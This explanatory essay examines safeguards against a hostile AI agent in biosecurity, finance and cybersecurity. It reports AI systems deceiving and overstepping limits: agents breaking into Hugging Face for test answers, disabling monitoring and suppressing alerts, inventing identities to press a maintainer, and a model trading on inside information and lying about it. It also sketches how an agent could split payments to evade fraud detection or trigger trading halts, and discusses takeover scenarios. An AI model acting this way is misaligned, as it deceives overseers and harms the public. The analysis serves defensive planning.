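An AI agent would need a place to work, supplies, and people or machines to do the physical steps, all for long enough to finish. It could try to hire trained people, but they would be riskier accomplices than money mules, who see only a bank transfer. A biologist would handle the materials for weeks and may well work out what they are for.

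A cloud laboratory, where machines run experiments that customers order over the internet, would reduce the number of people involved. The Congressional Research Service describes automated laboratories that need little or no human participation. At present they are much better at routine liquid handling than at complicated procedures. The company that owns the machines can also inspect the instructions it receives, and it has to buy the DNA it uses. Cloud laboratories make a lack of skill less of an obstacle, but they also add another place to check customers, provided their operators make those checks.

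General-purpose robots could eventually remove more of the need for people. RAND, an American research organization, warns that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. It thinks existing robot security practices could reduce the danger if manufacturers apply them properly.

Customer checks would be less likely to stop an AI agent already working in a research laboratory, because it would have a legitimate login and its orders would come from a customer the supplier had already verified. The supplier would know which institution was buying, but not whether a person there had decided to place the order. Sequence screening would still apply, and the laboratory could require a scientist to approve every order.

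### Cleaner air and earlier warning

Once a disease is spreading among people, checks on suppliers no longer help. Patrick Huie quotes the biosecurity researcher Kevin Esvelt, who advises planners to assume the adversary is smarter than they are and has examined their defenses. Esvelt therefore prefers physical barriers between people and germs, such as a device that uses air pressure to keep microbes away from the wearer's face.

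Ventilation replaces indoor air, filters remove particles from it, and ultraviolet lamps inactivate germs in it. If a room receives four times as much clean air, the concentration of germs eventually falls to about a quarter. The number of infections doesn't always fall as far. In the Wells–Riley model, a standard description of airborne infection, the chance of catching a disease is

1 − e^(−d)

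where d is the dose a person breathes in, measured in units that make infection likely. Cutting the dose from 0.1 to 0.025 reduces the chance from 9.5% to 2.5%, nearly fourfold. Cutting it from 3 to 0.75 reduces the chance only from 95% to 53%. Clean air therefore helps least in the long, close contacts that spread disease most.

Masks also block germs of any kind, but if a disease spreads before causing symptoms, people won't know they need them. Most laboratory tests would miss the disease too, because they detect only particular known pathogens. Broad detection sequences whatever genetic material is in a sample, such as sewage, to find anything new that is becoming more common. If each case infects three others every five days, raising the alarm 15 days earlier would mean raising it when there were 1/27 as many new cases.

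Detection is passive in the sense that it doesn't require guessing the attacker's plan, but unlike a filter, it protects people only if someone acts on the early alarm. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats COVID-19 as a stress test that exposed failures in existing monitoring.

### Buterin's arithmetic

In one ending of *AI 2027*, a misaligned AI kills almost everyone with engineered diseases in 2030. Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* that the attacker in this scenario has astonishing technology while everyone else's defenses barely improve. He suggests that improving air quality could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediately telling infected people to isolate by a factor of 3, and strengthening the immune defenses of the airways by a factor of 1.5, for a combined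 factor of 18.

A disease's reproduction number is the average number of people each infected person infects. An 18-fold cut would lower a reproduction number of 18, about the top of the usual range of estimates for measles, to 1. Each case would then lead to one more, so the outbreak would stop growing, but it wouldn't shrink until immunity built up or people took further precautions.

Buterin offers the three factors as rough guesses, without measurements to support them. Only the air treatment is fully passive, because isolation requires a fast test and a person who can afford to stay home, and people would have to accept the immune treatment.

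The calculation also assumes that the measures reach everyone. If each reaches only a share c of transmission, and the gaps fall independently, the new reproduction number is

R × (1 − ¾c) × (1 − ⅔c) × (1 − ⅓c)

where R is the number without any protection. The table works this out for diseases that start at 18, 6 and 3.

| Share of transmission each measure reaches | Starting from 18 | Starting from 6 | Starting from 3 |
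|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 1.64 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| 80% | 2.46 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 6.25 | 2.08 | 1.04 |

The most contagious diseases keep spreading even at 90% coverage. If all three measures miss the same tenth of transmission, perhaps because it happens in poor or crowded homes, each case would infect an average of 2.7 people instead of 1.64. But a disease that starts at 3 infections per case would stop growing with coverage of little more than half. Partial protection also slows an outbreak. At 1.64 infections per case, new cases would take about nine rounds of infection to grow a hundredfold, compared with fewer than two at 18.

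An AI agent could plan around these defenses before releasing anything. Clean air doesn't protect against diseases that spread through food, water or insects, and Buterin excludes mosquito-sized drones and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules) from his argument. Once released, a disease is less adaptable than the agent that released it. It may evolve, but not by deliberately working around a building's filters, whereas an intruder on a computer network can examine the defenses and choose another way in.

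Protecting enough buildings would take years. Buterin concedes that some of his measures are unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world, and he relies on other AI systems to speed up the work. Tom Davidson, in the discussion under Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), also expects broad physical infrastructure to take several years. An attacker could strike before then, while only some places are protected.

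### Whether AI could kill everyone

In 2025, a RAND team studied whether AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would try. The team tested the hypothesis that no scenario makes AI conclusively an extinction threat, and examined nuclear war, disease and climate change. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*.

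The team concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but an AI would also have to find and kill the communities that isolated themselves. Extremely potent greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable if an AI produced enough of them unnoticed.

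Vermeer writes that in every scenario, the AI would fail unless it had four things: the goal of causing extinction, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to win people's help and hide what it was doing, and the means to keep running after society collapsed.

The Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group, objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an advanced AI would not be limited to the methods RAND examined. It also argues that an AI could take control without killing nearly everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the country's 9 million people. Once in control, an AI could kill the remaining people over any length of time. Abram Demski similarly argues, in reply to Buterin, that a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any its opponents can describe.

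The critics are right that ruling out the listed methods doesn't rule out others. But an unspecified method can't be tested, and no study of disease can settle the assumption that a superintelligence could always find one. The details that can be examined make a quick and complete victory for the AI look difficult. Kokotajlo, a lead author of *AI 2027*, grants that the reality might be more like a messy war than the scenario's clean strike, although he still thinks humanity would probably lose.

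Whether filters could prevent extinction is also a poor standard for deciding whether to install them. A pandemic that killed 1% of people would kill about 80 million, and measures that reduce its spread would be worth having even if they could not stop a superintelligence.

Combined attacks are a more practical concern because they could disable measures that look independent. Buterin says his defenses work only if no single AI controls security everywhere, hacks all the defenses at once or persuades people not to protect themselves. Ventilation needs electricity, and many large buildings control their fans over a network. An agent that broke into those controls could turn off the fans during an outbreak, so hospitals have good reason to keep a manual override and a supply of masks.

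## Financial and legal safeguards

Stock exchanges halt trading for everyone when prices fall too far in a day, whatever the cause. Most other financial and legal safeguards require more information than the size of a price drop. A bank has to identify its customer, fraud software has to recognize a suspicious payment, and a court has to find somebody responsible.

### Stopping the market

During most of the American trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index from the previous close stops trading in all stocks for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day.

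Suppose the index starts at 100 and a fund's trading program has a bug that makes it sell without limit. At 95, other programs that sell in falling markets join in. At 93, the exchange halts trading. The fund's staff find the bug and switch the program off, investors learn that no bad news explains the fall, and some of them decide that 93 is cheap. When trading resumes, the panic is over. The exchange didn't need to know about the bug, and the halt would have worked as well after a typing error or a false rumor. In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, a five-second pause in one heavily traded futures contract was enough for its price to start recovering.

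A trader who knows what triggers a trading halt can plan around it. Suppose the index has fallen to 94 and an AI agent has to raise cash for its fund within minutes. A halt at 93 would leave it unable to sell, so it sells immediately. Other agents make the same calculation. The halt rule thus contributes to the panic it was meant to interrupt, as the agents' combined sales push the index to 93.

Human investors also change their behavior in response to trading halts. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Prices reached both limits on the first trading day and again three days later, and regulators suspended the rule that evening. They said the rule wasn't the main cause of the falls but had led some investors to sell early.

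An agent could also cause a halt on purpose. Exchanges halt individual stocks as well as the whole market, and a small company's shares are easier to move than an index. If the agent sells $1 million of the shares to trigger a halt and buys them back afterward for 3% more, it loses $30,000, but it still makes a profit if a bet it placed elsewhere gains more than that from the halt. This takes capital and leaves records with brokers, so it is much harder for an agent that has only a login. An exchange could make such plans harder by keeping the trigger secret, but honest investors would then not know when they might be unable to sell.

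Stopping trades is also easier than stopping the systems that place them. In his presentation *AI and financial stability* (2025), the economist Jon Danielsson notes that firms may depend so heavily on their AI systems that switching them off would cause more disruption than leaving them on. He adds that the systems may anticipate a shutdown and adapt to it.

Danielsson nevertheless wants central banks to publish some triggers. Central banks usually prefer to keep traders guessing about when they will step in. If a central bank instead committed to supporting a market automatically after a 10% fall, a strategy that makes money only after a 15% fall would no longer be worth attempting. A trading halt, by contrast, only postpones the sale. A badly designed commitment would encourage firms to take bigger risks because they expect a rescue.

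### Crises that move faster than supervisors

When a shock hits, each bank or fund can stay, by holding its investments or buying more, or run, by selling and calling in loans. Suppose that staying through a real crisis costs a firm 30 and running from a false alarm costs it 2. If p is the chance of a crisis, running is better when

30 × p > 2 × (1 − p)

which is true for any p above about 6%. Every firm that runs makes a crisis more likely and so gives the others more reason to run. In Danielsson's account, a firm should therefore work out what the majority will do and do it first.

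Using a game-theoretic model, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) find in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* that AI amplifies the weaknesses that already make finance fragile: heavy borrowing, shortages of ready cash and poor information about who owes what to whom. AI systems process information faster than people and often rely on the same data, so they are more likely to reach the same conclusion at the same time. According to *AI financial crises*, VoxEU's summary of the argument, stress that might once have taken days or weeks to unfold does so in minutes or hours.

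The systems can also steady prices. If they classify a shock as minor, they will buy while nervous people sell. AI could therefore make small shocks rarer and large ones worse, a pattern that would be hard to see in ordinary years.

These conclusions come from a model and from reasoning about incentives, and nobody has yet observed a banking crisis caused by AI agents. The best precedents involve older, simpler technology. Danielsson points out that programmed trading contributed to the crash of October 1987 and to several flash crashes. He also argues that AI has little to learn from, because crises happen about once in 43 years and nobody knows in advance how banks and governments will respond. He considers this dangerous because firms will rely on AI systems most in the situations where those systems have the least data. But an agent that set out to profit from a crisis would face the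 same shortage of data.

### Capital rules and reports

Capital rules require banks to fund part of their lending with their owners' money. A bank with $8 of capital behind $100 of loans can lose 8% of the loans before its depositors and other lenders lose anything. The capital protects them whether a recession, a thief or an AI agent causes the losses, as long as the losses don't exceed it.

The rules become less reliable where they try to measure risk. Under international standards, a bank generally needs less capital for assets that regulators consider safer. Suppose it needs $8 for every $100 of ordinary loans but only $1.60 for every $100 of a supposedly safe security. The same $8 then supports $500 of the security, and a 1.6% loss on the security wipes out the $8. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bought large amounts of mortgage securities that turned out to be riskier than their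 ratings indicated. An AI agent told to earn the highest return on capital could, without breaking a rule, search the whole rulebook for the assets whose real risk most exceeds their official risk.

Supervisors are supposed to notice such a buildup from the reports banks send them. Danielsson describes the present system as PDF reports, database dumps and conversations. Supervisors can learn little from these about positions that an agent changes every few seconds. Supervision is also divided among agencies, and an attacker needs only one gap between them. Danielsson recommends that firms report which AI models they use, where the models run and whether many firms depend on the same suppliers. Such reports would help supervisors find a shared weakness in advance, but in a crisis that lasts an hour, a bank can count only on the capital it already has.

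The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, took up some of these concerns in a consultation report published on June 10, 2026, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The report's 12 practices cover governance, the management of AI systems from development onward, cybersecurity and outside suppliers, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reported that the board "strongly" encouraged firms' directors to consider safeguards against AI risks. The board has since finalized the practices, but it cannot require anyone to follow them.

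Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board and governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20 governments on August 31 to warn that advanced models could threaten the financial system through their effect on cybersecurity (Roland, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*, 2026). *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026) adds that the letter raised the growth of borrowing in financial markets as a related concern. The main danger Bailey described is therefore a cyberattack on an already fragile financial system, rather than a trading agent that outsmarts other traders.

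### Who holds the account, and what looks normal

Before a bank opens an account, it asks for an identity document, checks the details against other records and, if the customer is a company, finds out who owns it. These checks are based on the assumptions that false identities are hard to produce and that the person who passes the checks is the one who will use the account.

AI weakens the first assumption. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes AISI's account of a test in which agents acted against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent used several invented online identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The case is evidence that agents will invent identities, but not that those identities could open a bank account, because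 a bank asks for much more proof of identity than a software project usually does.

The second assumption can fail even when nothing is forged. A bank whose customer lets an AI assistant pay invoices is in the same position as a DNA supplier that receives an order from a laboratory's agent. The check is still useful because the bank knows whom to call and which account to freeze.

Fraud monitoring is supposed to catch what identity checks miss. Software compares each payment with the customer's history and holds the ones that look unusual. Since fraud is rare, even good software produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of a million payments are fraudulent, and the software catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. The bank's staff have to find 90 frauds among more than 10,000 alarms. Banks already use AI for some of this work. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial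 Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the limits of human review at that scale shaped the board's advice on oversight.

An adaptive agent can try to make its payments look normal. If the bank's software would flag a $90,000 payment nine times in ten, the agent could send 100 payments of $900 instead. If each had a 0.5% chance of raising an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm would be 39%. The bank can respond by adding up a week's payments to the same recipient, which reveals the $90,000 total. Finding the total is much harder if the agent spreads the money over many recipients, but each recipient needs an account, and another bank has to check the account holder.

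Authorities can sometimes recover stolen money even when monitoring fails. In November, the FBI said the United States had seized $1.2 billion of the cryptocurrency taken from the exchange Binance.

### Schneier's hacks

The gap between the official risk of a security and its real risk is an example of what Schneier calls a hack, which is anything a system permits that its designers neither anticipated nor wanted. A tax code has vulnerabilities, known as loopholes, and accountants exploit them. Sports, frequent-flyer programs and legislatures have vulnerabilities too. Schneier developed the idea in a keynote at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2026, and published a version in November as *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*.

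Schneier warns that a person might give an AI system the world's tax codes and ask for profitable loopholes, or that the system might use a loophole on its own while carrying out an ordinary instruction. He considers the second case worse because people might never find out. It can happen without malice because people leave most of what they want unsaid, and others have to fill in the rest from context. Someone fetching coffee for a friend knows not to snatch a cup from a stranger, but a system that lacks this background may accept any solution that meets the stated goal.

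His oldest AI examples come from simulations. A program playing soccer learned to kick the ball out of bounds, because the opposing goalkeeper then had to leave the goal to throw it back in. A robot vacuum cleaner meant to avoid bumping into things learned to drive backward, because it had no sensors in the back. He also discusses Volkswagen cars that detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. Human engineers wrote that cheat, but he argues that an AI system asked to design a powerful engine that passes the test might find the same cheat without anyone realizing.

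The table separates what has already happened from what Schneier and others expect.

| Area | Observed | Projected |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated tasks | Programs repeatedly reach a goal by means their designers didn't want | |
| Computer networks | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to a test | More frequent and more harmful cases |
| Finance | In a simulation, a model traded on inside information and lied about it | Agents using loopholes in real markets without anyone having asked |
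| Tax and other law | Researchers used language models to find loopholes in German law | Agents exploiting loopholes faster than lawmakers can close them |
| Politics | People exploit procedures, as with the filibuster | AI systems doing the same |

Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn ran the finance experiment that Danielsson cites. They instructed the model to obey securities law as well as to make a profit. Schneier (2026) describes the German result in *AIs Hacking the Law*. He quotes the researchers as saying they found a substantial number of loopholes and know of no earlier record of any of them. They published only those they thought nobody could use to cause serious harm, and they proposed ways to exploit them but did not report trying any. Schneier calls this work early.

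There is strong evidence that AI systems find unintended solutions, and fairly good evidence that they can find legal loopholes when asked. It is still a prediction that they will look for loopholes in real tax or finance work without being asked. The lack of known cases is weak evidence against this, because a tax return that uses an unknown loophole looks like any other. A government would have to audit AI-prepared returns to find out whether it is happening.

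Unlike a computer, which carries out a flawed instruction exactly as written, a judge can refuse to read a statute in a way that defeats its purpose. The German researchers accept that courts absorb most exploits this way. Many tax authorities can also disregard arrangements whose only purpose is to avoid tax. But a court decides one dispute at a time, often after years, and cheap legal reasoning could produce thousands. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Schneier thinks that AI could help find loopholes before anyone uses them, but that legislatures are far too slow to close them the way companies patch software.

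### Collusion without an agreement

Some financial harms are illegal only if people agree to cause them. For example, competition law generally allows two traders to adopt the same cautious strategy independently, but not by agreement. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) examines what happens when trading algorithms learn such strategies by themselves.

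The paper starts with a theoretical model of speculators who have private information about an asset's value, then replaces the speculators with programs that learn by trial and error. Yang (2025), in a discussion of the paper, identifies the learning method as Q-learning, in which a program keeps a score for each action it can take in each situation and updates the score after seeing the result. The programs repeated the same trading game until their behavior stabilized. They earned more than they would have under competition, without agreement, communication or intent.

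A simplified example with invented numbers shows the first way this happens. Two traders know that a share priced at $100 is worth $110. Every 1,000 shares they buy between them raises the price for both by $1.

| | First trader buys | Second trader buys | First trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 3,333 | 3,333 | $11,111 |
| Both hold back | 2,500 | 2,500 | $12,500 |
| Only the second holds back | 3,750 | 2,500 | $14,062 |

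The first trader can gain about $1,560 by not holding back for one round. But the price then rises to $106.25 instead of $105, so the second trader can tell that something has changed and start competing. Each round of competition costs the first trader about $1,390 compared with holding back, so two rounds more than erase the gain. Programs that have learned this pattern can keep their profits high without exchanging messages, because each can detect from the price when the other stops holding back.

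Fair Observer describes the second mechanism as a learning bias that the algorithms share. After a large trade loses money through bad luck, an algorithm may score large trades too low and stop trying them, even if they would be profitable on average. If every algorithm has this bias, they all trade too cautiously and profit from the lack of competition. No algorithm is punishing another, so a regulator who looked for threats would find none.

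In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the former hedge fund risk manager Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. This is a fair point about language and law, and it is also why the result matters. A regulator who has to prove an agreement would have no case, although other investors would lose as much as if the traders had explicitly agreed. The greater weakness of the result is that the evidence comes from simulations with simple learning programs. Real markets have many more kinds of trader, and a newcomer could profit by competing with the cautious ones.

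### Punishment, and the people behind the agent

Criminal penalties deter people who have something to lose. A fraudster who has a 20% chance of getting caught and would pay $1 million to avoid the sentence faces an expected penalty of $200,000, so a fraud that would bring in $100,000 isn't worth committing. An AI agent has no savings or years of freedom to lose, and the law doesn't treat it as a person who can own property or stand trial. Danielsson observes that neither jail nor losing a bonus matters to an AI agent. A developer could train an agent to count fines as a cost, but it would still break the law whenever the gain was large enough or detection unlikely enough.

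Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind. Prosecutors can charge a manager who orders an AI agent to rob a bank, but if the manager asked only for a finished report and the agent committed a crime while producing it, there may be nobody to convict. Civil law is more flexible, since a company can owe damages for carelessness even if it intended no harm.

Schneier (2026), in *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior*, objects to reports that AI systems have "gone rogue" because, he argues, the phrase draws attention away from the people who gave the instructions, often the AI companies themselves. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a similar argument when he sued OpenAI on November 16 over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable"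 because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

The suit's claims, which California has yet to prove, rely on the state's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that endangers the community. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bonta called the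 attack one of "80 known incidents", which could support either side's account.

An agent also depends on people and companies that have done nothing wrong so far. It needs a bank or exchange to move money, a hosting company to run on, and usually a customer who pays for both. All of them have assets to lose, and banks can also lose their licenses, so the threat of liability gives them a reason to watch for trouble even though it has no effect on the agent. Before any trial, a host that receives credible evidence of an attack can shut down the machines in minutes, whoever owns them, and a bank can freeze the account.

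They can only do this for agents they can see. Boone writes that, according to the lawsuit, OpenAI found in October that agents it used internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. Without monitoring records, a court would find it harder to establish what happened and who should have stopped it. An agent running on stolen computers has no paying customer to trace, and a host in another country may ignore a court order.

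Liability also becomes a weaker incentive as the possible harm grows beyond what a developer can pay. Suppose monitoring costs a developer $2 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $100 million accident from 5% to 1%. A developer that would have to pay the full damage saves an average of $4 million a year, so the monitoring is worth buying. If the developer has only $30 million to lose, it saves $1.2 million, which is less than the monitoring costs. Governments could require developers to carry insurance, as they do for drivers, but insurers would have to set prices based on very little history, and no insurer could cover a catastrophe.

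## How AI helps defenders, and where the help stops

Liability gives a company a reason to prevent attacks, but the company also has to be able to prevent them. AI can help, because a model that finds software flaws for an attacker can also find them for the software's maker. Even if both sides have equally good models, defenders have advantages that attackers can't easily copy. But defenders lose much of the benefit wherever a person still has to check, write or install a repair.

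### Looking first and seeing more

The maker of a program has its source code, the version that programmers write and read. An attacker targeting closed software usually has only the compiled version, a long list of instructions for the chip, which is harder to understand. Makers of open-source software don't have this advantage because anyone can read the source code, but only the maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after a project, can change the official copy.

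The maker can also search for flaws before anyone else does. Suppose the company behind the clinic's records software has a model check every change before release. Any flaw the model catches then never reaches customers, so attackers can't exploit it and the clinic doesn't need a patch for it. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox while testing Claude Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). That was more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier model. Some of the 271 had probably been in Firefox for years, and people who never update still have them.

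AI developers can extend this head start by giving defenders a new model early. When Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing on April 7, it shared the unreleased Mythos Preview with a group that included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The project began with about 50 partners, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. The clinic isn't a partner, but it uses software the partners make, so it can benefit from their repairs.

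AI can also shorten the time between an alarm and a response, as it did for Hugging Face's investigators. At a bank in Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a thief took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. One success doesn't show how many frauds the model would miss, but responding faster could help defenders a lot. The fastest attack on AISI's hardened network took more than five hours, and software that revoked a stolen credential within a minute of the first alarm would interrupt most attacks of that length.

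Automatic responses also take effect when the software is wrong. If a hospital's software checks 20,000 logins a day and wrongly blocks one in 1,000, it will lock out 20 staff every day, some while they are treating patients. An attacker could also cause lockouts deliberately. Requiring a person to approve each lockout avoids these problems, but the hospital can then respond only as fast as that person does.

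### More effort helps attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examined what happens when attackers and defenders both increase their efforts. The offense-defense balance describes whether a given capability or investment helps attackers or defenders more. In their model of software flaws, a flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender hasn't found it. The expected number of useful flaws is

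a × (N − d) ÷ N

where N is the total number of flaws, a is the number the attacker finds and d is the number the defender finds.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side independently finds a share q of them, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker is left with 100 × q × (1 − q) flaws to exploit. If each side finds 10%, the attacker finds ten flaws, but the defender has already fixed one of them, which leaves nine. If each side finds 50%, 25 are left, and at 90% the number falls back to nine. Better tools for both sides therefore help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and after that they help the defender.

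Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. A wall along half a border does little good if an army can walk around it, so the second half adds much more protection than the first. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. But the pattern isn't universal. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the attacker to keep gaining if a ship and its attacker both fire more missiles, because some interceptors always miss and the ship can't fill the whole sky with them.

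In his reply to *AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin relies on the later, defense-friendly stage. He argues that mature cybersecurity strongly favors defense, and that the rapid technical progress the scenario assumes would also let defenders reach that stage. His argument holds in the model if defenders find a large majority of the flaws, find them faster than programmers add new ones, and fix them before an attacker uses them. The table gives the number of flaws left to the attacker when defenders fix everything in time and when they don't.

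| Share of the 100 flaws each side finds | All found flaws fixed in time | 95% fixed in time | 70% fixed in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| 50% | 25.0 | 26.3 | 32.5 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 13.1 | 33.3 |
| 100% | 0 | 5.0 | 30.0 |

If defenders fix in time only 70% of the flaws they find, the later stage almost disappears. The attacker can use about as many flaws when each side finds 90% of them as when each finds half, and can still use 30 when both sides find them all. At that point only faster repairs will help the defender, because a better bug-finding model has nothing left to find.

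An adaptive agent may also need just one flaw. If each side finds 99% of the flaws and the defender fixes everything it finds in time, the attacker still has one usable flaw on average. Defenders who reach the favorable stage will suffer fewer break-ins but still need ways to limit the damage from each one.

The assumption that attackers and defenders search for flaws independently is probably too pessimistic. If both use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap favors the defender. The overlap may be smaller if they use different models, since the AI attackers that Jain and colleagues compared often found different attacks. Those attacks didn't exploit software flaws, but the result still gives software makers a reason to search with several models, including the open-weight ones that criminals can use.

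### More flaws than people can fix

Project Glasswing has produced the best evidence so far on how fast defenders can fix the flaws AI finds. By May 22, its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Companies have fixed flaws quickly in code they own. Within three weeks of releasing a scanning tool for business customers, Anthropic reported that one of its public models had helped patch more than 2,100 flaws.

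Fixing open-source software has been much slower. Claude models search a project for possible flaws, and an outside security firm then usually reproduces each one, judges how serious it is and writes a report. The maintainers have to design a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and release it. The table compares the totals for May in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* with those for November on Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard.

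| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number still waiting for a fix tripled from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Between the two dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and fixed about three. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the queue, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

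The real backlog may be somewhat smaller. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside review, so some will be false alarms, and maintainers may decide that some real flaws aren't worth fixing. Anthropic also doesn't learn of every repair. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck calculated that maintainers had fixed only 0.8% of the findings, but its total included every possible flaw, many of them unreviewed.

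Despite these problems, flaws have become easy to find but are still hard to deal with. Anthropic says that human review limits how many reports it can send, and that many confirmed flaws haven't yet reached a maintainer. A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers were already receiving many poor AI-written bug reports from other people, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

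Models can draft repairs as well as find flaws, and this will probably help. A maintainer still has to make sure that a repair doesn't break the software for the people who use it. Maintainers who accept AI-written repairs without reviewing them save time but create a risk for every program that uses their code.

### When customers install the repair

A repair protects only the computers that receive it. When the maker of the clinic's records software releases an update, somebody at the clinic has to notice it, check that it works with the billing system and restart the server when no patient is waiting. A hospital has to do this for thousands of machines, and some of its medical devices may no longer get updates.

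The WannaCry worm showed how harmful this delay can be. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw in March 2017. The worm spread 59 days later, infecting hundreds of thousands of computers whose owners hadn't installed the patch and forcing British hospitals to cancel appointments. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches, which predates the current generation of AI agents, gives a more systematic figure. It estimated that organizations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on a US government list of those that attackers were already using.

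Releasing a patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what changed. Software makers conventionally wait about 45 days after the patch to publish the details of a flaw, assuming that users will have updated by then. That assumption was already optimistic, and it becomes dangerous if an AI agent can compare the two versions and write an exploit in an afternoon.

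Automatic updates would remove most of the delay, but organizations have good reason to hesitate. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals. Delaying an update by a few days would protect a hospital from a similar mistake but leave it exposed to attackers in the meantime. Anthropic advises organizations to shorten these delays and to strengthen measures that don't depend on any single patch, such as a second login step and thorough logs.

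### Proving that a flaw can't exist

Formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that software has a stated property, avoids the queue for a whole class of flaws. Suppose the clinic's software copies each patient's name into a space for 64 characters without checking the name's length. A longer name will overwrite whatever comes next in the computer's memory, and an attacker may be able to choose a name that makes the computer run the attacker's commands.

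A tester might try a few long names and a fuzzer might try millions, but a proof covers every possible name. It shows that a name of up to 64 characters fits and that the program refuses anything longer. A separate program confirms that each step of the proof follows from the rules. An agent could then probe the software forever without finding a flaw of this kind, so the protection doesn't depend on the attacker lacking money, skill or patience.

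Proving that a program handles memory correctly is worthwhile because memory errors account for roughly two-thirds of the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard that have a public catalog number. But such a proof would not have stopped some of the worst flaws, such as one in the chat program Rocket.Chat that let a stranger bypass the login and gain an administrator's powers.

Formal verification used to take far too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, a small kernel (the core program that controls what other programs can do), took 20 person-years. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). Claude also found bugs that people had missed for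 years, and had to patch some of them before it could complete the proof.

The comparison with seL4 overstates the fall in cost, because the seL4 proofs cover much more. They show that the kernel meets its specification. In August, Proofcraft (2026) completed a further proof, for a common type of chip, that the kernel stops one program from getting another's data without permission. One of Claude's proofs shows only that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

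The method is already spreading to more common hardware. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof covering the whole run of a Linux program on x86, the chip design in most office computers and servers. The proof applies to the compiled program, so it doesn't rely on the compiler translating source code into chip instructions correctly.

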